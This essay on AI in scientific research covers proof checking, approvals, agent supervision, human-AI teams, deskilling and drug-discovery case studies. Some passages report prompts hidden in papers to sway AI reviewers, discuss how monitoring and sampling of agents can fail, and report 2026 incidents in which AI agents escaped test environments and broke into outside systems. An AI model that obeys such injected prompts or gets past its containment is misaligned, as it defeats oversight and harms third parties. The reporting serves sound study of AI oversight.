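AI may be able to check proofs as well as write them, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia uses one program to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another to look for flaws and send the proofs back for revision. In February 2026, it solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof, the best result. AI can also find specific faults quickly. When Bastounis and colleagues told Astra which step of the Navier–Stokes proof worried them, it located the mismatch with the Lean code in under three and a half minutes.

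It is less clear that AI can give a final verdict. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model got six or seven out of ten problems basically right in a second round of First Proof. That is impressive for research mathematics, but a reader who doesn't know which three or four are wrong has to check all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

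AI reviewers can also raise false alarms. When the Monash mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the October manuscripts, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may be right, but checking its claim would require the same audit.

Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch reports that some published papers have contained prompts addressed to AI reviewers, such as "Give this paper a good review". A language model might follow such an instruction, whereas a human reviewer would ignore it or not notice it.

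Even an unreliable checker can save time if it screens outputs before a person sees them. Suppose an AI checker rejects 80% of unusable outputs and 10% of usable ones, and the AI system tries again after every rejection. In the ten-hour example, 63% of attempts are usable and pass the checker, and another 6% pass but are unusable. About 91% of the outputs the person sees are therefore usable, and her average time falls from 5.5 hours to 3.4, assuming the extra attempts add almost no time.

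But this assumes that every attempt has a fresh 70% chance of success. Suppose instead that the system always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the other 30%. On those 30%, it keeps trying until a wrong answer gets past the checker, so the person still receives a wrong answer 30% of the time and her average is back at 5.5 hours. The wrong answers may also be harder for her to catch, because each has already passed one check.

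A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two checkers that each miss a tenth of all errors will together miss only a hundredth if their mistakes are unrelated, but DeBardeleben's warning about models with the same training data also applies to checkers. This is a good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement. Lean's kernel and the liver tissue tests of Co-Scientist's suggestions are two examples, since neither relies on the texts used to train the models.

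## Supervision, permission and responsibility

Even if a plan for a drug trial is correct in every detail, nobody may give a patient the drug until an ethics board and a regulator agree. They must decide whether to accept the risk that remains after the plan has been checked. AI can help with the analysis behind that decision, but as DeBardeleben points out, even a very good estimate of a risk doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

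### Permission before the work starts

Ethics boards weigh the risks to the people in a study against the knowledge the study could produce. In the United States, one experienced reviewer can approve many low-risk studies, while riskier ones need a meeting of the full board. The rules set no deadline for review, so the wait depends partly on how often the board meets. If it meets once a month, an application waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting, and may wait another month if the board asks for changes.

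Biosafety committees do a similar job for work that could expose people to dangerous organisms. Under National Institutes of Health guidelines, some genetic experiments need a committee's approval before they begin, others require only that the committee be notified when they begin, and the safest need neither. Shared facilities may also require a safety review before anyone can run an instrument.

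The FDA requires a 30-day wait before a drug's first trial. Once the trials are done and the company has applied for approval, the agency aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing period, or within six months if the drug has priority. A standard review therefore takes about a year, so even an instant decision would remove only a small part of the time a drug takes to reach the market. Most of that time goes to the trials that produce the evidence the FDA asks for.

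So far AI seems to have sped up the paperwork more than the approvals. A language model may draft an application in an hour instead of three weeks, but the 30-day wait remains. If AI helps a university's scientists submit 30 applications a month to a board that can consider 20, the backlog grows by ten a month. AI also gives regulators something new to decide. Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded two AI systems for laboratories and medicine, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that it is still unclear how companies should record AI's part in an experiment and report it in regulatory filings.

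Approving a whole range of work at once could save more time. Capable, the startup with the 24-hour turnaround, got its animal protocols approved in advance. Cong suggests a similar rule for AI agents in laboratories: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." A committee could then review one protocol that covers 200 experiments instead of 200 separate requests. It would no longer look at each experiment, so the limits in the protocol would have to be right. Unusual ideas would still need separate, slower approval, which might encourage researchers to stick to work that is already approved.

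### Supervising thousands of agents

Suppose a company runs 30,000 research agents, and each needs one decision from a person per eight-hour shift. At two minutes per decision, that is 1,000 hours of work, or a full shift for 125 people. If the agents work around the clock, the company needs 375 people across three shifts. If each agent needs ten decisions per shift instead of one, the company needs 1,250 people per shift.

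Two minutes is also very little time to understand what an agent has been doing. DeBardeleben notes that a team of agents can make thousands of decisions between two human checks, and that a long debate among agents can leave the supervisor unable to tell what they concluded. He cites Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that so many actions can overload people until they approve them routinely. Each of the 125 reviewers would handle 240 requests a day, and someone who has approved the last thousand will probably approve the next one too. The company would then be paying 125 salaries for very little protection.

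The table shows four ways to reduce the load. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that ten of the day's 30,000 decisions would cause harm.

| Response | Example | Human time per day | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer approval points | Each agent asks once every five days | 200 hours | A mistake can continue for days before anyone sees it |
| Sampling | People look at a random 5% of decisions afterwards | 50 hours | Most harmful actions go ahead unseen |
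| Automated monitoring | A program flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones | About 10 hours | Computing power, and protection from whatever the program misses |
| Approval by level of risk | People spend ten minutes on each of the riskiest 2% | 100 hours | Protection from dangerous steps that look safe |

Sampling works best for common faults. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten harmful actions. If a fault caused 100 of them a day, the chance would be over 99%. Either way, sampling finds these actions too late to prevent them.

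Monitoring saves the most human time, but only about one in 34 of its alerts would be real, so reviewers could again start to dismiss them out of habit. It also uses computing power. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that OpenAI wants its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. With a fixed supply of chips, such monitoring would reduce the number of agents a company could run from 30,000 to 25,000. An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, so DeBardeleben wants controls outside the agent that can pause its work at machine speed.

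He proposes that institutions decide, based on risk, which actions are only advisory, which need approval and which an agent may perform alone. Drafting a proposal carries less risk than reserving time at a facility or changing the settings of an experiment. But several steps that each look harmless may still be dangerous together.

Better records could make each decision easier. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects research agents and puts approval points between the stages of a project. The system keeps the evidence, objections and earlier decisions together, and sends a project back a stage if an objection remains unresolved. This seems sensible, but Yao and colleagues say their case studies don't establish that it makes research more reliable or efficient in general.

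### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to outside systems during security evaluations. Both companies then stopped part of their research, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
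|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Certain frontier training, including some for its Astra model | Two weeks | Improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs | Until 28 August | Set stricter safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repaired weaknesses and barred internet access |
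| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Added new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Added automated monitoring |

The first two rows are based on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which adds that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. OpenAI says it reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These experiments needed no patients or mice, and the computing power and researchers were ready, but the work could not resume without permission.

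In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its existing safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of the month, it announced pauses of its own. Reuters reported that outside cybersecurity testing had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but that some high-risk environments remained on hold until staff could review them by hand.

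OpenAI's September pause followed another incident in which a model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defences and repaired what they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported in October that their pilot review had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

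It is hard to say how much these pauses slowed research. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. But neither stopped all of its research, and the company had shown in August that it could move computing power from restricted models to others. The largest runs, however, waited longer than two weeks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress."

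### Slowing down on purpose

Anthropic has since slowed some of its work without an incident to prompt it. In its October share filing, the company said it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. It also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

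*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development enough to manage its risks, but rejects a complete stop. Amodei says the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, for work on security and on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls this very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader there asked whether Anthropic might just use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway, and outsiders can't tell. Oversight takes researchers as well as time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work.

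*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and that this period could grow. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. The aim is to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In the earlier example, each gain led to another 1.5 times as large every six months, or 2.25-fold growth a year. Adding 14 days to each cycle reduces that only to about 2.12-fold, while adding two months reduces it to about 1.84-fold.

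The effect may be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in an existing model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures depend heavily on that model's assumptions, but the reason for the small effect is convincing.

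Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. If rapid self-improvement took six more generations, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could answer part of this objection if they can report what they find.

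### Delay or protection?

People who see approval as mostly removable delay have a good case when it comes to queues. Waiting two weeks for a meeting doesn't make an application any safer. More frequent meetings, parallel reviews and advance approval can all save time without making review less careful.

Others argue that the examination prevents damaging errors. OpenAI's September pause supports this view, since the tests uncovered weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Prevention can also save research time. Suppose 100 projects share a laboratory and each waits four weeks for review, a total delay of 400 project-weeks. An accident that closed the laboratory for a year would delay them by 5,200 project-weeks. The reviews would save time overall if they prevented more than one such accident for every 13 groups of 100 projects. If only the ten riskiest projects in each group needed review,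 preventing more than one accident per 130 groups would be enough, provided the prevented accidents would have come from those ten.

Nobody knows how often reviews prevent accidents, because a prevented accident leaves no trace. Everyone notices the delays, which may lead researchers to undervalue review. Reviewers have an incentive to be too cautious, because people are more likely to blame them for an accident they allowed than for a discovery they delayed.

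### Who answers for an agent's work

DeBardeleben argues that some decisions need a person or institution that others can hold responsible. Accountability works because people and institutions face later consequences for misusing authority. A physician can lose her licence, and a laboratory can lose its funding. Training may make an AI agent behave well, but present agents don't face consequences like these. An institution that lets an agent control the equipment in an experiment therefore remains responsible for what the agent does. If this argument is right, the need for someone accountable is a limit on research that better reasoning alone can't remove, even if agents make every technical choice better than people would.

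The usual reply is that responsibility doesn't require a person to approve every action. The law can make a firm liable for what its agents do, and the firm can buy insurance and hire auditors. Amodei's proposals partly take this approach. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, regulators could block dangerous training, and companies would remain liable for damage. DeBardeleben's position is also compatible with this approach, since he wants a named institutional owner for each consequential action, even if no person chose the steps that led to it.

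Liability can work well when money can repair the damage. Suppose the 30,000 agents make 7.5 million decisions in a year of 250 working days, and without reviewers one of those decisions would cause $5 million of damage. The 125 reviewers, at $150,000 each, would cost about $19 million. A firm that had to pay for the damage would save about $14 million by not employing them, and might reasonably do so.

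This arrangement is much weaker if the damage could exceed everything the firm owns, or if someone could die. Insurers also need a long record of accidents to set a fair price, and research agents are too new to have one. A law could make a firm responsible for a patient in a trial or a dangerous organism in a laboratory, but someone there would still have to decide whether to take the risk.

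## When people and AI together outperform either alone

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's work may improve accountability without improving the work. People often do better with AI than alone, which researchers call augmentation. Complementarity, or synergy, is a stricter standard that requires the team to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

Two experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time, but only in the second did people and AI together outperform either alone. In the first, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's advice. The advice helped, but they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. In the second, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI.

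### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, which means the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone, if scores follow a bell curve. But teams scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

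Results varied widely around the average. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, teams beat the better partner by 0.19, though with only 34 such results the true effect could be zero. Which partner was better alone mattered more than the type of task. When the person was better, the team beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

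These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of them tested classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than today's language models. There was some reason to expect newer systems to do better, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

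So far, people and AI together have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat unaided people, by 0.53. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included a comparison with the AI alone. In those, teams did worse than the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers excluded. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this could reflect other features of those experiments.

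The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work and included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Their comparison is also demanding, because they identified the better partner after seeing the results. Someone starting a new kind of task may not know which partner will do better.

Some teams of people and AI do outperform either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, with recommendations from a standard optimisation program. Those who also saw a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people without that advice and the model without people. This result is strong, but it covers only three versions of one business problem.

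In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research judgement, each human expert worked with a coding agent that ran the experiments, but Claude Opus 5.5 was faster on average in the expert's role. On problems with a fixed goal and quick scores, adding a person may therefore no longer improve the team, though the tests don't show how well an expert and the model could have done by choosing experiments together. A person seems more likely to help on open-ended questions, where agents working alone have written papers that experts rejected.

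In *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Eren and Perez (2025) argue that people and AI working together produce more creative and trustworthy science than automation alone. They offer no new data for this, but they sensibly ask that tests of scientific AI report both how well people do with the system and how well it does alone.

One widely cited paper that seemed to provide this sort of evidence can't be used to support or refute any claim about AI in research. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper in November 2024. It described what happened when a materials laboratory adopted AI. Major newspapers covered it and the European Central Bank cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth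 of its findings, and asked for its withdrawal. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on it, but older articles and forecasts still cite it.

### Different information and different errors

A person and an AI can together outperform either alone only if each contributes something the other lacks, such as information. A language model may have learned from thousands of papers that a biologist has never read, while the biologist may know that the freezer failed last weekend and spoiled half the samples. If both work from the same data and literature, the second opinion adds much less.

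People and AI can also outperform either alone when they make different errors. Suppose an AI system misses 10% of the errors in a set of analyses, a person misses 20%, and the team corrects any error that either one finds. If their misses are independent, the person also misses 20% of the errors the AI misses, so together they miss 2% (0.10 × 0.20). But if the person misses everything the AI misses, the team misses 10%, the same as the AI alone.

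Adding a person to check for errors reduces the number missed only if the person catches some that the AI misses. If the AI misses 10% of errors and the person misses half of those, the team misses 5%, however good the person is at finding the errors the AI catches. Two checkers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 5% of sound analyses, the team flags nearly 10% of them.

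People are more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes if they see its answer first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends working out when the person and the AI should each give a judgement before they communicate, and when to settle a disagreement with an experiment.

### Knowing when to defer

When a person and an AI give different answers, someone has to choose between them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives two conditions that must both hold for complementarity, meaning that the team outperforms each partner alone. If the team keeps every answer on which the partners agree, it differs from the AI only when it sides with the person, so it beats the AI only if the person is right in more than half of those cases. Likewise, it beats the person only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases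 where the team sides with the AI.

They tested this on seven medical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. The table shows one dataset where the team failed to do this and one where it succeeded, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| | Knee scans | Videos of bowel growths |
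|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Final decision | 77% right | 80% right |
| Score if the right partner had always prevailed | 95% | 87% |
| Clinicians kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | 91% of the time | 64% |
| Clinicians switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 16% of the time | 77% |

The radiologists reading knee scans had more to gain. They and the AI were both wrong at first in only 5% of cases, about the rate expected if their errors were independent. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they usually stuck with their own answer, so they missed most of the possible gain.

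Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in all four failures, clinicians rejected the AI's correct advice more often than they accepted it, and seldom gave up a correct answer of their own. This suggests a different problem from the "dominance trap" the researchers describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was simulated in all four cases, so the clinicians may have had little reason to trust it. A real system with a known record might have persuaded them more often.

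Someone who is quite good at spotting an AI's mistakes can still make a strong AI's answers less accurate. Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's wrong answers but also changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, the person corrects 150 and spoils 28, which raises the total to 822. If the AI gets 950 right, the person corrects 25 and spoils 38, which lowers the total to 937. This person's changes reduce accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 93% of the time. As AI improves, people therefore have to overrule it more selectively or not at all.

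### What happened in chess

In chess, people with computers could still beat computers alone for some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two American amateurs running several chess programs won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players than some of their opponents, and Kasparov credited their win to how they worked with the programs. They knew when to look deeper and which program to defer to.

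Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, most top-level games now end in draws, so people have little left to add. This history is weaker evidence than an experiment because the players, programs and hardware all changed at once, but it shows that a real advantage for mixed teams can be temporary.

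Research differs from chess, where both partners can see the whole board and the rules define winning, so the person has no private information and no say in the goal. People's contribution will probably fade soonest in research tasks that resemble chess, such as making code run faster, and last longer where people know things that nobody has recorded or where someone has to decide what is worth finding out.

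### Comparative advantage

People may keep useful work even if AI is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. This depends on what each worker gives up by doing a job, not on who does it best.

Suppose an AI system can do 12 data analyses or write four laboratory protocols in an hour, while a scientist can do one analysis or write two protocols. The AI is faster at both, but it could do three analyses in the time it takes to write one protocol. The scientist could do only half an analysis in the time they take to write one.

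Suppose a laboratory has ten hours each from a scientist and an AI, and needs 20 protocols. If the AI writes them in five hours, it can do 60 analyses in the other five. The scientist adds ten, for a total of 70. If the scientist writes the protocols instead, the AI can do 120 analyses. The second arrangement produces 50 more analyses, even though the scientist is no better than the AI at either task.

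This works because the AI's time is limited. DeBardeleben expects machine reasoning to keep using energy, hardware and time, and AI companies currently have too few chips for everything they want to do with them. But suppose the laboratory could buy as many extra hours of AI as it wanted for $2 each. The AI would then write a protocol for 50 cents, so the laboratory would have no reason to pay the scientist, who writes two an hour, more than $1 an hour. The scientist would still have a comparative advantage in protocols, but writing them would pay too little to live on.

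The argument also fails if working with people takes too much of the AI's time. If the AI can write a protocol in 15 minutes, but briefing the scientist and checking the result takes it longer, it should write the protocol itself. The same is true if extra mistakes in the scientist's protocols ruin enough experiments to cancel the gain.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

People can also accept AI errors they would have avoided alone. In the study of bowel videos, when the clinicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 36% of the time. The team still did better overall because the clinicians accepted the AI's good advice even more readily.

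A slower danger is that people lose the skill they need to correct the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after.

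The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it.

However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or work without it, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out that differences in workload or other differences between patients affected the results. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than before AI arrived. That difference could be due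 to chance, but it suggests that something besides lost skill may have lowered the detection rate.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Some of these seven did few examinations in the last period, and once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same before and after.

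Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, especially among beginners, who would normally have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI damages skill is therefore weak, but a small loss could matter. In the example of independent errors, if a person's miss rate rises from 20% to 40%, the team's rises from 2% to 4%.

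Research also faces the problem of scientists who never acquire the skill. DeBardeleben notes that junior scientists develop judgement by doing delegated work, such as running simulations and interpreting the results, and that they learn from failed runs and messy data which results should surprise them. If agents do this work, laboratories will have to train people some other way. He mentions a practice from aviation and nuclear control called "manual gates", in which organisations leave some steps of an automated process to people so that they stay in practice. But a laboratory that has its junior scientists analyse one dataset in ten by hand gives up about a tenth of the time AI would have saved on analysis.

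## Mixed teams at work in science and mathematics

Most experiments on people working with AI use short tasks with known answers. Research takes months or years, and its answers may stay uncertain long after the project ends. Most evidence on mixed teams in research therefore comes from accounts of single projects, which at least show how people and AI divided the work.

Google's Co-Scientist worked with people on antibiotic resistance, liver fibrosis and leukaemia. Robin, from FutureHouse, looked for a drug for dry macular degeneration. At Stanford, a group of AI agents called the Virtual Lab designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the coronavirus. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a workspace where mathematicians direct AI agents. Anthropic had Claude agents search DNA databases for unusual enzymes. A team mostly from Anthropic built automated alignment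 researchers, agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models.

| Project | Posed the question | Generated candidates | Chose among them | Ran the tests | Judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance (Co-Scientist) | People who knew the answer | AI | AI ranking | People, before they asked the AI | People, against their own findings |
| Liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | People | AI, and one scientist | Experts | People | People |
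| Leukaemia (Co-Scientist) | People | AI | Oncologists | People | People |
| Macular degeneration (Robin) | People, who named the disease | AI | AI ranking, which people followed | People | AI, with a human check |
| Nanobodies (Virtual Lab) | People | AI | A scoring formula | People | People |
| AI co-mathematician | Mathematicians | Mathematicians and AI | Mathematicians | AI, by computation and proof | Mathematicians |
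| Enzyme search (Claude) | People, in broad terms | AI | AI | People | Anthropic's scientists |
| Automated alignment researchers | People, who chose the benchmarks | AI | AI, using scores | A program | Automated tests, then people |

People posed the question in every project, although Anthropic's question was very broad. They also did all the physical laboratory work. The projects differed much more in who chose among the candidates.

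### AI proposes and people select

In the leukaemia project, people restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists read its 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and picked five. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of these, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, so Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

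Nobody tested the 25 drugs that the oncologists rejected, so the result doesn't show how much their selection helped. If five drugs drawn at random from the 30 would also have produced three successes, the selection didn't improve the success rate.

In a second round, Co-Scientist worked without expert feedback and had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of its suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on non-cancerous cells took 180 nanomolar, which is a promising gap. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 would harm non-cancerous cells before it had much effect on those two types.

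In the liver project, two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Gary Peltz's two did. This doesn't compare AI alone with a human, because experts selected Co-Scientist's three targets from its top-ranked hypotheses, according to the Co-Scientist paper. And if the five targets had been divided between Co-Scientist and Peltz at random, both successful ones would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

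Peltz also had good reasons for his choices. Guan and colleagues explain that drugs against one of his targets had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models. The mouse and organoid results for that target seem to conflict, and nobody knows which model is closer to human patients. Twelve of the paper's 21 authors work for Google's parent company, which is another reason for an independent laboratory to repeat the study.

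The antibiotic-resistance case was more a test of Co-Scientist than a joint project. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, José Penadés says that when Google asked his team to try the system, they realised they should give it a question they had already explored. His team's paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, explains that they did this because an AI's hypothesis can take decades to validate. They had solved the question but not published the answer, so they could check the system's hypothesis at once.

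The design was clever, but it covered only one question, and Penadés has said that all the pieces of the answer had already been published separately. The real collaboration began afterwards, when his team assessed the AI's five highest-ranked hypotheses and found that some opened new lines of work in their laboratories. That work may eventually provide better evidence, since nobody knew the answers in advance.

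Having people choose which proposals to test makes most sense when tests take a lot of time or money and an expert can recognise a good proposal by reading it. If each proposal takes 20 minutes to read, 30 of them take ten hours, far less than weeks of laboratory work. But 3,000 proposals would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time reading, so the AI would have to do most of the selecting by ranking the proposals itself.

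Experts may also be unable to see much difference between proposals. In a small blind evaluation, experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but it was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 2.5.

### AI plans and people do the bench work

In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that took over more of the reasoning, starting with only the name of a disease. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms and chose one, which was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it ranked 30 existing drugs that might do this. The researchers tested the top five and uploaded the data. Robin analysed the results, then suggested a follow-up experiment and more drugs. Of the next ten they tested, ripasudil, a glaucoma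 drug approved in Japan, had the largest effect.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a person's analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The person also subtracted a background signal, but it was too small to explain the difference. The researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration of the best drug from the first round, and they acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need tests at other doses.

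Ghareeb and colleagues describe Robin as "poised to accelerate the pace of drug discovery". This is a prediction, because the main text doesn't report how long the project took or compare it with one that didn't use Robin. Robin also couldn't remove the wait for cells to mature. According to the methods, once the cells had filled the dish, they needed another seven days before a test that took about four hours.

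Robin's idea also had a source in the literature, a single paper showing that the best drug from the first round helped human retinal cells clear debris. Robin's contribution was to connect this finding to dry macular degeneration, which is useful but easier than predicting the effect without prior evidence.

People had to work out the exact steps of each experiment, because Robin writes only outlines. They also substituted beads for the eye-cell fragments Robin had suggested, though the standard cell line they used was one of two options it had offered. Robin's data analysis depended heavily on experts' instructions. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven AI systems by the stages of research they automate, and marks Robin as automating only hypothesis generation.

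The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents, also left the physical work to people. One agent acted as principal investigator and set the agenda, others played specialists such as an immunologist, and another looked for errors. The agents built a design process from existing protein software and applied it to four known nanobodies. According to a summary of the work in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, this produced 92 designs. Laboratory tests identified two that had gained the ability to bind to newer variants of SARS-CoV-2.

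A success rate of two out of 92 may be adequate if a laboratory can make and test all 92 designs together. But there is no matching set of designs from human protein engineers, or from random changes to the same four nanobodies, so it is hard to say whether the agents did well.

Leaving the bench work to people suits fields with standard tests and laboratory staff who already know how to run them. Using AI for the rest saves time on reading and planning but not at the bench. A plan can fail because it calls for materials the laboratory can't get. A faulty AI analysis can also send the next round of experiments in the wrong direction if nobody repeats the analysis by hand.

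### The enzyme dispute

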